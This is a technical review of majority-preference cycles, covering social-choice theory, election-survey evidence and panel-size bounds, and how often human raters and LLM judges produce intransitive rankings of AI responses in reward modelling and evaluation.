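The effect of having an even number of raters fades slowly as the panel grows. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, calculate how quickly the chance that a given response is the Condorcet winner approaches its large-panel limit under impartial culture. With m raters, the first correction to that limit is proportional to 1/√m, and its coefficient depends only on whether m is odd or even.

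### When the responses differ in quality

Liu and colleagues extend their impossibility result to raters with shared preferences. They use the Luce model, in which each response i has a positive weight λᵢ. A rater builds a ranking from the top down, picking each response from those remaining with probability proportional to its weight. If A, B and C have weights of 9, 6 and 4, A comes first with probability 9/19 and B then comes second with probability 6/10, so the ranking ABC has a probability of 28 per cent. Equal weights make every ranking equally likely, which is impartial culture.

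If all the weights lie between two fixed positive bounds, the chance of a cycle is again at least 1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n), but the constants now depend on those bounds and on the number of raters. The chance of a Condorcet winner also falls at the rate Sauermann found for impartial culture, apart from logarithmic factors. With an even number of raters, it falls roughly as 1/n. The result for Condorcet winners still holds if a few raters have arbitrary preferences. In a panel of five, for example, one rater may rank the responses in any way, as long as that ranking is independent of the other four.

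Liu and colleagues call it surprising that even a strong favourite eventually stops being a Condorcet winner. Suppose one response has a weight of 9 and all the others have a weight of 1, so each rater has a 90 per cent chance of preferring the favourite to any given rival. With three raters, a given rival wins the majority 2.8 per cent of the time. The favourite will usually beat three rivals, but among 1,000 rivals, about 28 can be expected to beat it. With 25 raters, the expected number is below 0.001. The favourite's problem is therefore the small panel, and a modest number of extra raters solves it even with a thousand rivals. (The rivals, which all have the same weight, will still almost certainly form cycles among themselves.)

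### Adding raters instead of responses

For a fixed set of responses with different weights, the probability of a cycle approaches zero as raters are added. Each rater is more likely than not to prefer the response with the higher weight, so with enough raters, the majority will almost certainly prefer the higher-weight response in every pair. The majority preferences then follow the order of the weights and cannot form a cycle.

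The next table compares three equally weighted responses with three whose weights are 9, 6 and 4. These weights give the same 60:40 splits between neighbours as the earlier example with separate raters for each pair.

| Raters who rank all three | Cycle, equal weights | Cycle, weights 9, 6 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 4.2% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 4.5% |
| 101 | 8.7% | below 0.05% |

A difference in quality hardly matters in a small panel, and the cycle rate even rises slightly from three raters to five. With 101 raters, cycles have almost disappeared. A cycle requires either that C beat A, which has a chance of about 3 in 100,000, or that B beat A and C beat B. The last two upsets each have a chance of about 2 per cent, but they rarely occur together because a rater who puts B above A is less likely than the others to put C above B.

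Other models behave the same way. The Mallows model starts from a reference ranking, and each swap of neighbouring responses needed to turn it into a rater's ranking makes that ranking less likely by a constant factor. Caizergues and colleagues call the model's large-panel limit trivial, because the probability that the reference ranking's top response is the Condorcet winner tends to one. Xia proves that if every ranking has some chance of occurring and one response has more than half the expected support against each rival, the chance of a tie for the top Copeland score shrinks exponentially as raters are added.

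This is consistent with the theorem of Liu and colleagues, which keeps the number of raters fixed while the number of responses grows. Weights confined to a fixed range must then get closer together. Suppose the largest weight is 81 times the smallest, so that raters prefer the best response to the worst 99 per cent of the time. If 300 responses are sorted by weight and divided into 100 groups of three neighbours, then in an average group only about 51 per cent of a large population would prefer the best response to the worst. A small panel ranks such a group almost at random, so each group has a cycle rate close to that of impartial culture, and with 100 groups at least one cycle is nearly certain. These cycles are among responses of almost equal quality, so putting them in the wrong order does little harm.

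### What the impossibility result establishes

Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will very probably fail to capture human preferences. Under the Luce model, this conclusion holds only if the preferences to be captured are the panel's majority verdicts. The chance that a rater prefers response i to response j is λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward of ln λᵢ. A reward that represents the underlying population therefore exists for any number of responses, and the cycles come from sampling error in a finite panel.

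If the panel is the whole group whose wishes count, such as a committee of five, its majority cycles are real, and no reward can reproduce them. If the raters are a sample from a larger public, a cycle may appear only because the sample is too small. A developer whose raters follow the Luce model could then fit the Bradley–Terry model to their individual votes, and the fitted rewards would approach the right ones as votes accumulate.

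The theorem shows that a small panel's majorities cannot reliably order a very large set of responses. It cannot show that a population's majority preferences form a cycle, because they never do in the Luce model. Evidence of such cycles has to come from real rankings, or from a model such as Sauermann's rotations, in which the population itself has a cycle that remains however many raters are sampled.

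Liu and colleagues defend their choice of limit by arguing that a developer has finitely many raters, whereas a language model can generate endlessly many responses. A reward model may have to score any of those responses, but the theorem assumes that the raters rank the whole set. In practice, raters compare only a few responses to each prompt, such as the four to nine in OpenAI's scheme for InstructGPT.

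Real panels are small too, so neither limit describes a typical set of labels, and the rates for small panels are a better guide. In the Habermas Machine data, for example, five people ranked four statements. If they had ranked them at random, 13.9 per cent of the questions would have had no Condorcet winner. The limit with many raters is the appropriate one for deciding whether a reward can represent a large population's preferences among a few responses.

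## Surveys of 253 elections and the conditions that prevent cycles

Raters who rank at random form cycles fairly often, but people rarely rank at random. The best evidence on how often real majorities form cycles comes from elections, where the options are parties or candidates. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) examined 253 national elections in 59 countries and found only one in which a cycle left voters without a Condorcet winner.

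### How often voters' majorities form a cycle

Ballots rarely record a full ranking, so Barbaro and Kurella used post-election surveys of about 1,700 people each. Respondents rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale from dislike to like. Barbaro and Kurella turned each person's ratings into a ranking, treating equal ratings as indifference and placing unrated parties last. They then compared every pair of parties by majority.

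All 212 parliamentary elections and 40 of the 41 presidential elections had a Condorcet winner. The exception was Peru's 2011 presidential election. Four other elections had a cycle among options ranked below the winner. The 253 elections contained 8,099 sets of three options, and five of these sets (0.06 per cent) formed a cycle. If the respondents had ranked the options at random, about 700 sets would have formed cycles.

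Based on these counts, and leaving aside even splits, 2 per cent of the elections would have a Copeland tie somewhere in the ranking, and 0.4 per cent would have one for first place.

To test how much the survey results depended on who was sampled, Barbaro and Kurella drew 10,000 new samples with replacement from each election's respondents. They checked each sample for a cycle that left no Condorcet winner. In 198 of the parliamentary elections and 34 of the presidential ones, none of the 10,000 samples had such a cycle. The highest rates in parliamentary elections were 18 per cent of samples for Peru in 2011 and 11 per cent for Iceland in 2003.

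The only cycle in the original data, in Peru's presidential election, is doubtful, because about 74 per cent of the new samples for that election had no cycle. When Barbaro and Kurella weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups, none of the 10,000 samples had a cycle, and Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 97 per cent of them. But the same weighting raised the share of samples with a cycle to 11 per cent for Croatia's 2007 election.

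The second check dealt with equal ratings. In a draft of January 2025, Barbaro and Kurella explain that cycles are less likely to appear when voters are indifferent, so a low rate of cycles might result from the coarse rating scale. They added a random number between −1.1 and 1.1 to every rating, which breaks nearly all ties and sometimes reverses a narrow preference. They repeated this 10,000 times for each election, and only four elections had cycles in more than 5 per cent of the repetitions. Iceland's rate fell to 2 per cent.

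Barbaro and Kurella list two exceptions from other researchers, who found a probable cycle in Denmark's 1994 national election and in the American presidential election of 2016. Barbaro and Kurella's own data begin in 1996, so they don't cover the Danish election. They also cite Desai and Kalandrakis, who studied 196 parliamentary elections and usually found no party that beat all the others, but always found at least one that lost to none. That result suggests close contests, which can tie Copeland scores without a cycle.

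They also found that the Borda winner matched the Condorcet winner in 93.4 per cent of cases, so the two rules disagreed about first place in roughly one election in fifteen. Such disagreements were far more common than cycles that prevented majority rule from choosing a winner, and may matter more to a developer choosing between voting rules.

Xia counted ties in PrefLib, a public library of preference data. Among 307 sets of complete rankings, first place was tied in 2.6 per cent (about eight sets) under Copeland's rule, with half a point for even splits, and in 1.6 per cent (about five sets) under Borda. The Copeland figure includes ties from even splits, so it is not a cycle rate. Xia warns against generalising from the collection. PrefLib classes it as election data, but some of it does not come from real elections, and some sets have more options than voters.

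### What carries over to raters of AI responses

Voters in these surveys judged between three and nine parties or candidates, which is similar to the four to nine responses that OpenAI's raters ranked. Each voter's ratings also give a consistent ranking, as do the judgments of a rater who ranks a whole set of responses. The survey results therefore provide little evidence about schemes in which a different rater judges each pair.

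Election surveys have far more respondents than AI responses have raters. A preference held by 55 per cent of the population almost always appears as a majority among 1,700 respondents, but it fails to do so about 40 per cent of the time among five raters. Parties also try to differ from one another, whereas one language model often writes several responses that say nearly the same thing.

The largest difference may be that voters share a scale. Barbaro and Kurella found that people rated a party lower the further it stood from them between left and right, and this distance alone accounted for about half the variation in ratings. They also found three underlying dimensions in the ratings from 49 per cent of elections, and two in another 34 per cent. A dominant scale evidently does much to prevent cycles even when it is not the only one.

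Some prompts have a comparable scale, such as how cautious an answer should be, but others do not. How often elections have cycles is therefore a poor guide to how often an arbitrary prompt will, and the direct evidence on that comes from AI preference data. The reasons elections have so few cycles are more useful here, because they can be stated as conditions on rankings and checked for any set of responses.

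### Preferences with a single peak

Suppose a user asks whether two painkillers are safe to take together. Four responses run from least to most cautious: A gives only the doses, B adds a warning, C offers general advice and recommends asking a pharmacist, and D declines to answer. If each rater has a preferred level of caution and likes responses less the further they are from it in either direction, the raters' preferences are single-peaked. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that such preferences produce a majority winner.

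Under this condition, raters may have different favourites, and a rater whose favourite is B may rank A and D in either order. But no rater may put B below both A and C, because B lies between them.

Suppose three raters rank the responses ABCD, BCDA and CBAD. B beats every other response, C beats A and D, and A beats D, so the Copeland scores are 3 for B, 2 for C, 1 for A and 0 for D. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022) point out in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* that none of these three rankings matches the majority order, BCAD.

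When the raters are ordered by their favourites, here A, B and C, the middle rater's favourite, B, wins. Every rater whose favourite is B or a more cautious response prefers B to A, and these raters form a majority because they include the middle rater and everyone on the more cautious side. Likewise, the raters whose favourite is B or a less cautious response form a majority that prefers B to C and D.

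Single-peaked preferences prevent cycles. If three responses formed a cycle, one of them, M, would lie between the other two on the scale. Some response X would beat M, and the third response, Y, would beat X. Any two majorities of the same panel share at least one rater, so someone would prefer Y to X and X to M. That rater would rank the middle response last of the three, which single-peaked preferences forbid. Any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so longer cycles are impossible too. With an even number of raters, even splits can still tie the scores, but the strict majorities cannot form a cycle.

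Some raters may break the condition because they want either a direct answer or an open refusal and like vague advice least. On a scale from direct answer (A) through hedged answer (B) to refusal (C), such a rater might rank the responses CAB. Combined with the rankings ABC and BCA from other raters, this produces the familiar cycle.

A few raters who put the middle response last can produce a cycle only when the contests are very close. If a share s of the panel prefers X to the middle response M, and a share t prefers Y to X, at least s + t − 1 of the panel must hold both preferences and so put M last. That is at least 10 per cent of the panel when both majorities are 55 per cent, and at least a third when both are two-thirds. In *Partial single-peakedness*, Feld and Grofman (1986) recall a simulation by Richard Niemi in which a consistent majority order became more likely as the share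 of single-peaked rankings rose.

The closest three-way contest in Barbaro and Kurella's data, the Dutch election of 2017, illustrates this. Among 938 respondents, the centrist party D66 led the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD led the left-wing GroenLinks by 376 to 368. D66 also led GroenLinks, so reversing the first two results would create a cycle. But respondents who prefer GroenLinks to the VVD usually also prefer D66 to the VVD, so adding more of them would help reverse the VVD's lead over GroenLinks but widen D66's lead over the VVD. Only respondents who rank GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 third would help reverse both results, and the sample had just 50 of them. Creating a cycle would take about 16 more, with no other new respondents to offset them.

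Equal ranks, which OpenAI's raters could give, weaken the guarantee because they can lead to a cycle even when everyone has the same scale in mind. Suppose four raters put A first and call B and C equal, three rank BCA, and two put C first and call A and B equal. A then beats B by 4 to 3, B beats C by 3 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. If the first four had completed their rankings as ABC and the last two as CBA, all nine would be single-peaked and B would win. *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates* (2019) shows that cycles can occur whenever a ranking only has to be compatible with a single-peaked one.

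### Value restriction

The proof for single-peaked preferences used only the fact that every set of three responses contains one that no rater puts last. Amartya Sen generalised this condition in 1966. Preferences are value-restricted if every set of three responses contains one that no rater puts first, one that no rater puts second, or one that no rater puts last.

For example, suppose responses A and B contain code and C explains the solution in words. Raters who want code put A and B above C, in either order, and raters who want an explanation put C above both. The four possible rankings are ABC, BAC, CAB and CBA. Each response comes last in at least one of them, so the preferences are not single-peaked, however the responses are arranged. But a cycle is impossible because C never comes second.

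The proof again uses the fact that any two majorities share at least one rater. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then some rater prefers A to B and B to C, and so ranks them ABC. By the same reasoning, another rater ranks them BCA and another ranks them CAB. Across these three rankings, each response is first once, second once and last once, so the preferences cannot be value-restricted.

Elkind and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose each rater may choose any ranking from a list of permitted rankings. If this rules out cycles for at least one odd number of raters, three or more, then the list must be value-restricted. Otherwise the list contains the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB for some three responses, and raters can choose among them in a way that produces a cycle.

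Each condition that prevents cycles limits raters to a short list of rankings. The table compares the number of possible rankings with the largest number that raters can hold between them under each condition, including single-crossing preferences, which depend on how the raters can be ordered.

| Responses | All rankings | Value-restricted | Single-peaked | Single-crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
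| 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 24 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 120 | 20 | 16 | 11 |
| 6 | 720 | 45 | 32 | 16 |

A large panel will almost always include someone whose ranking breaks these conditions. Barbaro and Kurella say that their surveys contain virtually every possible ranking, so none of the conditions holds exactly in any large election. Cycles are still rare because the other voters outvote the few whose rankings break the conditions.

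### Raters who can be put in a line

Sometimes the raters have a natural order even when the responses do not. Preferences are single-crossing if the raters can be ordered from left to right so that, for every pair of responses, everyone who prefers one is to the left of everyone who prefers the other. Economists apply this condition to taxation, because if a voter prefers a high tax rate to a low one, voters with lower incomes usually do too.

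Raters who agree about the facts but weigh two criteria differently satisfy the condition. Suppose everyone agrees how much detail and how much brevity each response has, and a rater with weight w on detail scores it as

w × detail + (1 − w) × brevity.

The difference between two responses' scores is a linear function of w, so it changes sign at most once. If raters are sorted by w, their preference between any two responses switches at most once along the order.

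| Response | Detail | Brevity | Score at w = 0.9 | At w = 0.45 | At w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 9 | 4.5 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 9 |

The three raters rank the responses ABC, CAB and CBA. C beats A and B, and A beats B, so the majority ranking is CAB, the same as the middle rater's. B is a poor compromise that the middle rater puts last. The preferences are not single-peaked, because each response comes last for one of the raters.

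With an odd number of raters, the majority order always matches the middle rater's ranking. If the middle rater prefers X to Y, the raters who disagree must all be on the same side of the middle rater. The middle rater and everyone on the other side therefore form a majority that prefers X to Y. Because the majority verdicts match one person's ranking, they contain no cycle.

Two criteria prevent cycles only if raters want as much of each as possible. Elkind and colleagues show that three raters can produce the standard cycle if each has a preferred length and level of formality, and likes responses less the further they are from that combination. Extending single-peaked preferences to two scales does not prevent cycles either, because every set of rankings of up to four responses then counts as single-peaked. With three scales, the same is true for up to 16 responses.

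### A shared view of quality and independent error

The conditions so far limit which rankings raters may hold. Another condition allows every ranking but assumes that the responses have a correct order, which all the raters are trying to judge. On each pair, every rater independently has a chance of at least 1/2 + d of choosing the better response. As in the Luce model, the majorities then settle into the correct order as the panel grows. Judging which of several programs has fewer bugs might meet this condition.

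List (2001), in *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles*, connects this with Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that if each voter is slightly better than chance, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. Even a tiny lean in the population is enough. If all six rankings of three responses are equally common, and a small share of the people who rank CAB switch to BCA, then B beats both A and C in the population, and the chance of a cycle falls to zero as the panel grows.

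Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent observations, shows how fast this happens. If m raters judge a pair, the chance that the majority prefers the worse response satisfies

P(wrong majority) ≤ exp(−2md²).

On average, at least a share 1/2 + d of the m raters choose correctly, so a wrong majority requires a shortfall of at least d. For any positive t, the chance of such a shortfall is at most exp(−tmd) times the average value of exp(t × total shortfall in votes). Each vote is either right or wrong, so that average is at most exp(mt²/8). The bound is smallest at t = 4d, where it equals exp(−4md² + 2md²) = exp(−2md²).

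With n responses there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the chance that at least one majority is wrong is at most the sum of the separate chances:

P(any wrong majority) ≤ (n(n − 1)/2) × exp(−2md²).

Five responses make 10 pairs. If raters split 60:40 on each pair, d is 0.1 and the bound is 10 × exp(−0.02m). The bound is at most 5 per cent when m is at least ln(200)/0.02, which rounds up to 265 raters. A panel of that size returns the whole correct order, and therefore no cycle, at least 95 per cent of the time. The next table gives the smallest odd panel for other cases.

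| Split on each pair | d | 3 responses | 5 responses | 9 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55:45 | 0.05 | 819 | 1,061 | 1,317 |
| 60:40 | 0.1 | 205 | 265 | 329 |
| 70:30 | 0.2 | 53 | 67 | 83 |
| 80:20 | 0.3 | 23 | 31 | 37 |

Halving d quadruples the number of raters needed, but adding responses increases it only slightly, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of pairs. The total number of judgements still rises quickly if raters judge each pair separately. For example, 265 raters judging 10 pairs make 2,650 judgements.

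These figures overstate how many raters are needed. Hoeffding's bound holds for any split at least as favourable as the one assumed, and exact binomial probabilities reduce the number from 265 to around 160. The calculation also treats every pair as equally hard. If only responses next to each other in the correct order split 60:40 and the other pairs follow the Bradley–Terry model, the four neighbouring pairs account for nearly all the risk of a wrong majority, and about 220 raters satisfy the same bound. Avoiding a cycle takes fewer raters than this, because most wrong majorities produce a wrong order rather than a cycle.

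The bound requires different raters to err independently, but it allows one rater's errors on different pairs to be correlated. It therefore applies whether each rater ranks the whole set or separate raters judge each pair. If most raters favor longer responses, a larger panel will still pick the longer response, whether or not it is better. This shared bias produces a wrong order without a cycle, so the developer won't find it by checking for cycles.

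### Wrong majorities are more common than cycles

Real election surveys also show how often a sample gets the order wrong. *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule* (Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman, 2002) treats each of its surveys from the United States, Germany and France as a complete population. It compares the majorities in 10,000 random samples of each size with those in the whole survey. Each case in the table has three parties or candidates.

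| Survey | Sample size | No consistent order | Correct winner | Correct full order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1996 | 5 | 3% | 63% | 29% |
| United States, 1996 | 20 | under 1% | 86% | 58% |
| United States, 1996 | 101 | about 0% | over 99% | 92% |
| Germany, 1976 | 3 | 2% | 46% | 11% |
| Germany, 1976 | 500 | about 0% | 66% | 65% |
| Germany, 1976 | 2,000 | about 0% | 81% | 81% |
| French Communists, 1988 | 3 | under 1% | over 99% | 77% |
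| French Communists, 1988 | 9 | about 0% | about 100% | 95% |

Samples of five Americans almost always had a consistent majority order, but it matched the order of the full survey less than a third of the time. The 3 per cent figure also includes inconsistencies that involve even splits. Across all the surveys, Regenwetter and colleagues found that a sample was more likely to give a wrong order than a cycle.

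The sample size needed depends largely on the closest contest. In the German survey, two parties were 2 percentage points apart (51:49). A majority of a 2,000-person sample favours the right party 81 per cent of the time, so this pair explains nearly all the errors. With d at 0.01, Hoeffding's bound would require more than 20,000 raters for three options. The smallest margin was 14 points in the American survey and 35 among the French Communists. Of those Communists, 53 per cent held the majority order.

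As with one rater per pair, a small panel can therefore produce Copeland scores without ties and still have the wrong order. A wrong order does less harm when the margin is smaller. If the population is split 51:49, choosing the less popular response disappoints only slightly more people.

### When criteria conflict

Raters may not share a view of overall quality even if they agree about each response's strengths. Suppose a user asks for feedback on a business plan. Response A has the most useful suggestions but avoids mentioning the plan's main flaw. Response B is blunt about the flaw but very long. Response C is short and fairly frank, with few suggestions.

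Three equally large groups of raters rank helpfulness, candour and brevity in different orders. Group 1 puts helpfulness first, then candour, then brevity. Group 2 puts candour first, then brevity, then helpfulness, and group 3 puts brevity first, then helpfulness, then candour. Each group gives its first criterion a weight of 4, its second 2 and its third 1.

| Response | Helpfulness | Candour | Brevity | Total, group 1 | Total, group 2 | Total, group 3 |
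|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 11 | 15 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 15 | 16 | 11 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 15 | 16 |

The groups rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB, so two-thirds majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. None of the raters has made a mistake, so a larger panel has no error to average out.

As with Sauermann's rotations, adding raters makes a cycle more likely. If each rater comes from a random group and ranks all three responses, the chance of a cycle rises from 22 per cent for a panel of three to 37 per cent for five, about 88 per cent for 25 and about 99.9 per cent for 101. List proves more generally that, with three options, the chance of a cycle approaches 100 per cent as the panel grows if the population's preferences follow Condorcet's pattern even slightly.

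The groups don't have to be the same size. A loses to B only if group 2 is a majority, and each of the other two contests likewise reverses only if one of the other groups is a majority. Shares of 45, 35 and 20 per cent therefore still produce the cycle, which disappears only when one group makes up more than half the total.

Two features of the example are less common. First, its three criteria rank the responses in rotation. If each group followed only its first criterion, and the criteria ranked the responses independently at random, the groups would behave like three random raters, and only one prompt in 18 would have a cycle. Second, the example has no good compromise response. A response D that scored 2.2 on every criterion would total 15.4 for every group. It would rank second in all three groups and beat each of the other responses by two to one. The other three would still form a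 cycle, so the Copeland scores would be 3 for D and 1 for each of the others.

A developer who can identify the criteria could ask raters about each one separately. In this example, the answers would be unanimous and free of cycles. The disagreement would remain, because someone would still have to decide how much each criterion should count.

### Why random rankings are close to a worst case

Impartial culture, the assumption that all rankings are equally likely, predicts far more cycles than the election surveys contain. *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles* (Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman, 2003) explains why by proving that, for three options and very large samples, no population gives a higher chance of a cycle than impartial culture unless the population's own majority preferences are already inconsistent.

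First, a large sample from a consistent population can have a cycle only if the population is evenly split on all three pairs. Suppose the population prefers A to B. It must then also prefer either C to B or A to C. Otherwise B would at least tie with C, and C would at least tie with A, which is inconsistent with a preference for A over B. A large sample reproduces both of the population's preferences, which together rule out a cycle in either direction.

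The second step compares the populations that are evenly split on every pair. For raters without equal ranks, a short calculation shows why random rankings are the worst of these. Any ranking agrees with either one or two of the preferences A over B, B over C and C over A. This forces the correlations between the three margins to add up to −1. In a large panel the chance of a cycle is

1/4 + (1/2π) × (the sum of the arcsines of the three correlations),

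which is highest when all three correlations are equal at −1/3. Impartial culture has exactly these correlations.

Allowing ties lowers the chance of a cycle further. Tsetlin and colleagues cite a simulation in which raters drew at random from all 13 rankings of three options, including those with ties, and cycles occurred 5.6 per cent of the time instead of 8.8. They warn against reading much into such reductions, since almost any departure from impartial culture makes cycles rarer, whether or not it is realistic. They conjecture that their result extends to more than three options.

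The result applies to very large samples, and a small panel can produce a cycle even when the population has none. Suppose 51 per cent of a population rank three responses ABC, and the rest are divided equally between BCA and CAB. The population's majority order is ABC. A beats B and B beats C by about three to one, but A leads C by only 51 to 49. A panel of 101 raters prefers C to A 42 per cent of the time, which creates a cycle. With 10,001 raters, the rate falls to about 2 per cent.

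## Cycles in judgements of language-model outputs

Election surveys contain very few cycles, but their respondents judged parties, not AI outputs. The largest collection of human votes on AI outputs comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026) turned these votes into matrices showing the share of votes each model won against every other model. They examined four matrices from the site's leaderboards and three from public data sets of similar votes. All seven have a Condorcet winner, but four also contain a cycle, so the majority preferences in those four do not give a consistent ranking of all the models.

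One of the four covers eight image generators, which Gharat and colleagues label A to H. The next table gives the Copeland scores from their matrix, counting a 50 per cent share as half a point.

| Model | Beats | 50 per cent against | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D, E, F, G, H | – | 7 |
| C | B, E, F, G, H | – | 5 |
| B | D, F, G, H | E | 4.5 |
| D | C, F, G, H | E | 4.5 |
| E | F, G, H | B, D | 4 |
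| F | H | G | 1.5 |
| G | H | F | 1.5 |
| H | – | – | 0 |

A wins at least 60 per cent of the votes against every rival. B, D and C form a cycle below A, in which B beats D with 52 per cent, D beats C with 52 per cent, and C beats B with 51 per cent. B and D have the same Copeland score. C scores higher than both, despite losing to D, because it beats E with 51 per cent.

Such narrow majorities could easily be sampling noise. A pair needs 10,000 votes before a 51 per cent share is two standard errors from an even split, and 2,500 votes before a 52 per cent share is. For the three public data sets, Gharat and colleagues required only one vote per pair, so some of those majorities may come from only a few users. In the largest of the text matrices, GPT-4 beats every other model, and the cycle that Gharat and colleagues give as an example involves three much weaker early models.

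These matrices compare whole models, and a cycle among models does not imply a cycle among responses to any prompt. Suppose all users agree that three models rank, from best to worst, ABC on coding, BCA on letter writing and CAB on arithmetic. If the three types of prompt are equally common, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A with two-thirds of the votes each, even though users agree on every prompt. Cycles on individual prompts can also run in opposite directions and cancel out when votes are averaged across prompts. The Arena votes therefore cannot show how often Copeland scores would tie on one prompt.

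### The missing count for single prompts

Nobody appears to have published the share of prompts on which the majority preferences of a panel of human raters form a cycle. Liu and colleagues proved that cycles become nearly certain as responses are added, but they cite a 2001 study of voters for their remark that cycles occur in real data. MultiPref has too few pairs per prompt to estimate the share.

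*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) deliberately constructs cycles among responses to the same prompt. It uses UltraFeedback, a collection of responses rated separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness, and selects groups of three responses where A beats B on one criterion, B beats C on another, and C beats A on a criterion chosen to complete the cycle. The resulting four data sets, with 216 to 363 cases each, are useful for testing whether a model can represent a cycle. They don't measure how often cycles arise, because no rater or majority applied a different criterion to each pair.

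A proper count of preference cycles would need an odd number of people to judge every pair among at least three responses to each prompt. It should report cycles, ties for the top score and equal ratings separately, and compare their rates with those for random rankings.

The Habermas Machine data come close to this design, with five rankings of four statements per question. They cover enough questions to estimate the share of questions without a Condorcet winner to within about one percentage point, and this estimate could be compared with the 13.9 per cent expected from random rankings. It would describe only panels of five. Finding out whether the wider public has a cycle on a given prompt would take many more raters for that prompt. Resampling those raters, as Barbaro and Kurella did with voters, would show how stable the result was.

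### One judge contradicting itself

Most published cycle rates are for language-model judges, which developers use because human labels are expensive. A single judge that compares three responses in pairs may choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Each response then has one win, as in the example with three raters who ranked the responses ABC, BCA and CAB.

A majority cycle among raters and a cycle in a single judge's verdicts produce the same Copeland scores but have different causes. A majority cycle can arise even when every rater is consistent, because the raters want different things. A judge's cycle means that its own verdicts conflict. If the conflict comes from random error, repeating each comparison and taking the majority will usually remove it. Repeating a poll will not remove a majority cycle that reflects people's real preferences.

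Repeated comparisons can sometimes tell the two apart. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested whether a model's choices could come from consistent rankings, with the model drawing one at random for each choice. For any three options, this requires

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2,

and the same for the opposite direction. The limit is 2 for the same reason as in a panel of consistent raters. If a judge makes each choice in the cycle 80 per cent of the time, the sum is 2.4, and no mixture of consistent rankings can produce it. At 60 per cent the sum is 1.8, which a mixture can produce even though the most frequent choices still form a cycle. The cycle among image generators has a sum of only 1.55, so it is compatible with users who each have a consistent ranking.

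Song and colleagues asked ten versions of Meta's Llama models to choose between gambles, not responses. They calculated 600 Bayes factors, which measure how well the data support one statistical model over another, and reported only 11 violations of transitivity. All 11 came from versions tuned for chat or instructions.

A single judge can also produce cycles, much as a divided panel can. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) describes a model's repeated choices as a mixture of several coherent orderings, which can combine into a cycle. Repeating the comparisons will not remove such a cycle, because it is present in the average that the repeated choices approach.

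### How often model judges produce cycles

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, took three models' responses to each prompt in AlpacaEval, a set of varied user instructions. An LLM judge compared each pair of responses four times, twice in each order, and the researchers averaged the results. They counted a prompt as non-transitive if the three averages contradicted one another. The table shows the percentage of non-transitive prompts for four sets of models.

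| Models A, B and C | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| A far ahead of B, B far ahead of C | 3.98 | 21.37 |
| A far ahead of B, B close to C | 5.96 | 22.48 |
| A close to B, B far ahead of C | 3.98 | 22.86 |
| All close | 8.45 | 20.87 |

GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed cycles about twice as often when the models it was comparing were evenly matched. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate barely changed and was close to the 25 per cent that coin flips would give. On more than 96 per cent of prompts, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences reversed when the responses swapped places.

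Position bias can produce cycles by itself. Suppose a judge always picks the response it reads first. If the order is random and each pair appears once, every verdict is a coin flip, and on average a quarter of triples are cyclic. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts gives an even split. For GPT-4-Turbo, Xu and colleagues report that averaging lowered non-transitivity by 17 to 44 per cent compared with random order. But GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were also non-transitive on some prompts where the order made no difference, so position bias is not the only cause. Asking the judge to reason before answering reduced position bias but increased non-transitivity. Letting it declare a tie increased both.

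The contradictions disappeared when preferences were averaged over all prompts. GPT-4-Turbo's average preferences formed no cycle in any of the 1,140 possible triples of the twenty models.

Other papers count cycles differently. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) reports both the share of cyclic triples and the share of documents with at least one such triple. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) presents a data set of human preferences between long answers and also tests model judges on sets of three answers to one question. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count prompts with at least one cycle among four responses and call this the Cycle Incidence Rate. In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) count the responses that belong to a group connected by a cycle of verdicts.

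| Source | Judges | What the percentage counts | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* | Four models, including GPT-4o mini | Cyclic triples | 0.8–4.1 |
| The same | The same | Documents with at least one cyclic triple | 33–50 |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o, Llama 4, Gemini 2.5 | Cyclic triples, with some triples classed as untestable | 4.7, 12.2, 15.3 |
| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | Five models, from GPT-5.2 (lowest) to DeepSeek-V3.2 (highest) | Prompts with a cycle among four responses | 5.0–8.2 |
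| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Max | Responses in a cyclic group, counting ties | 68.0 |

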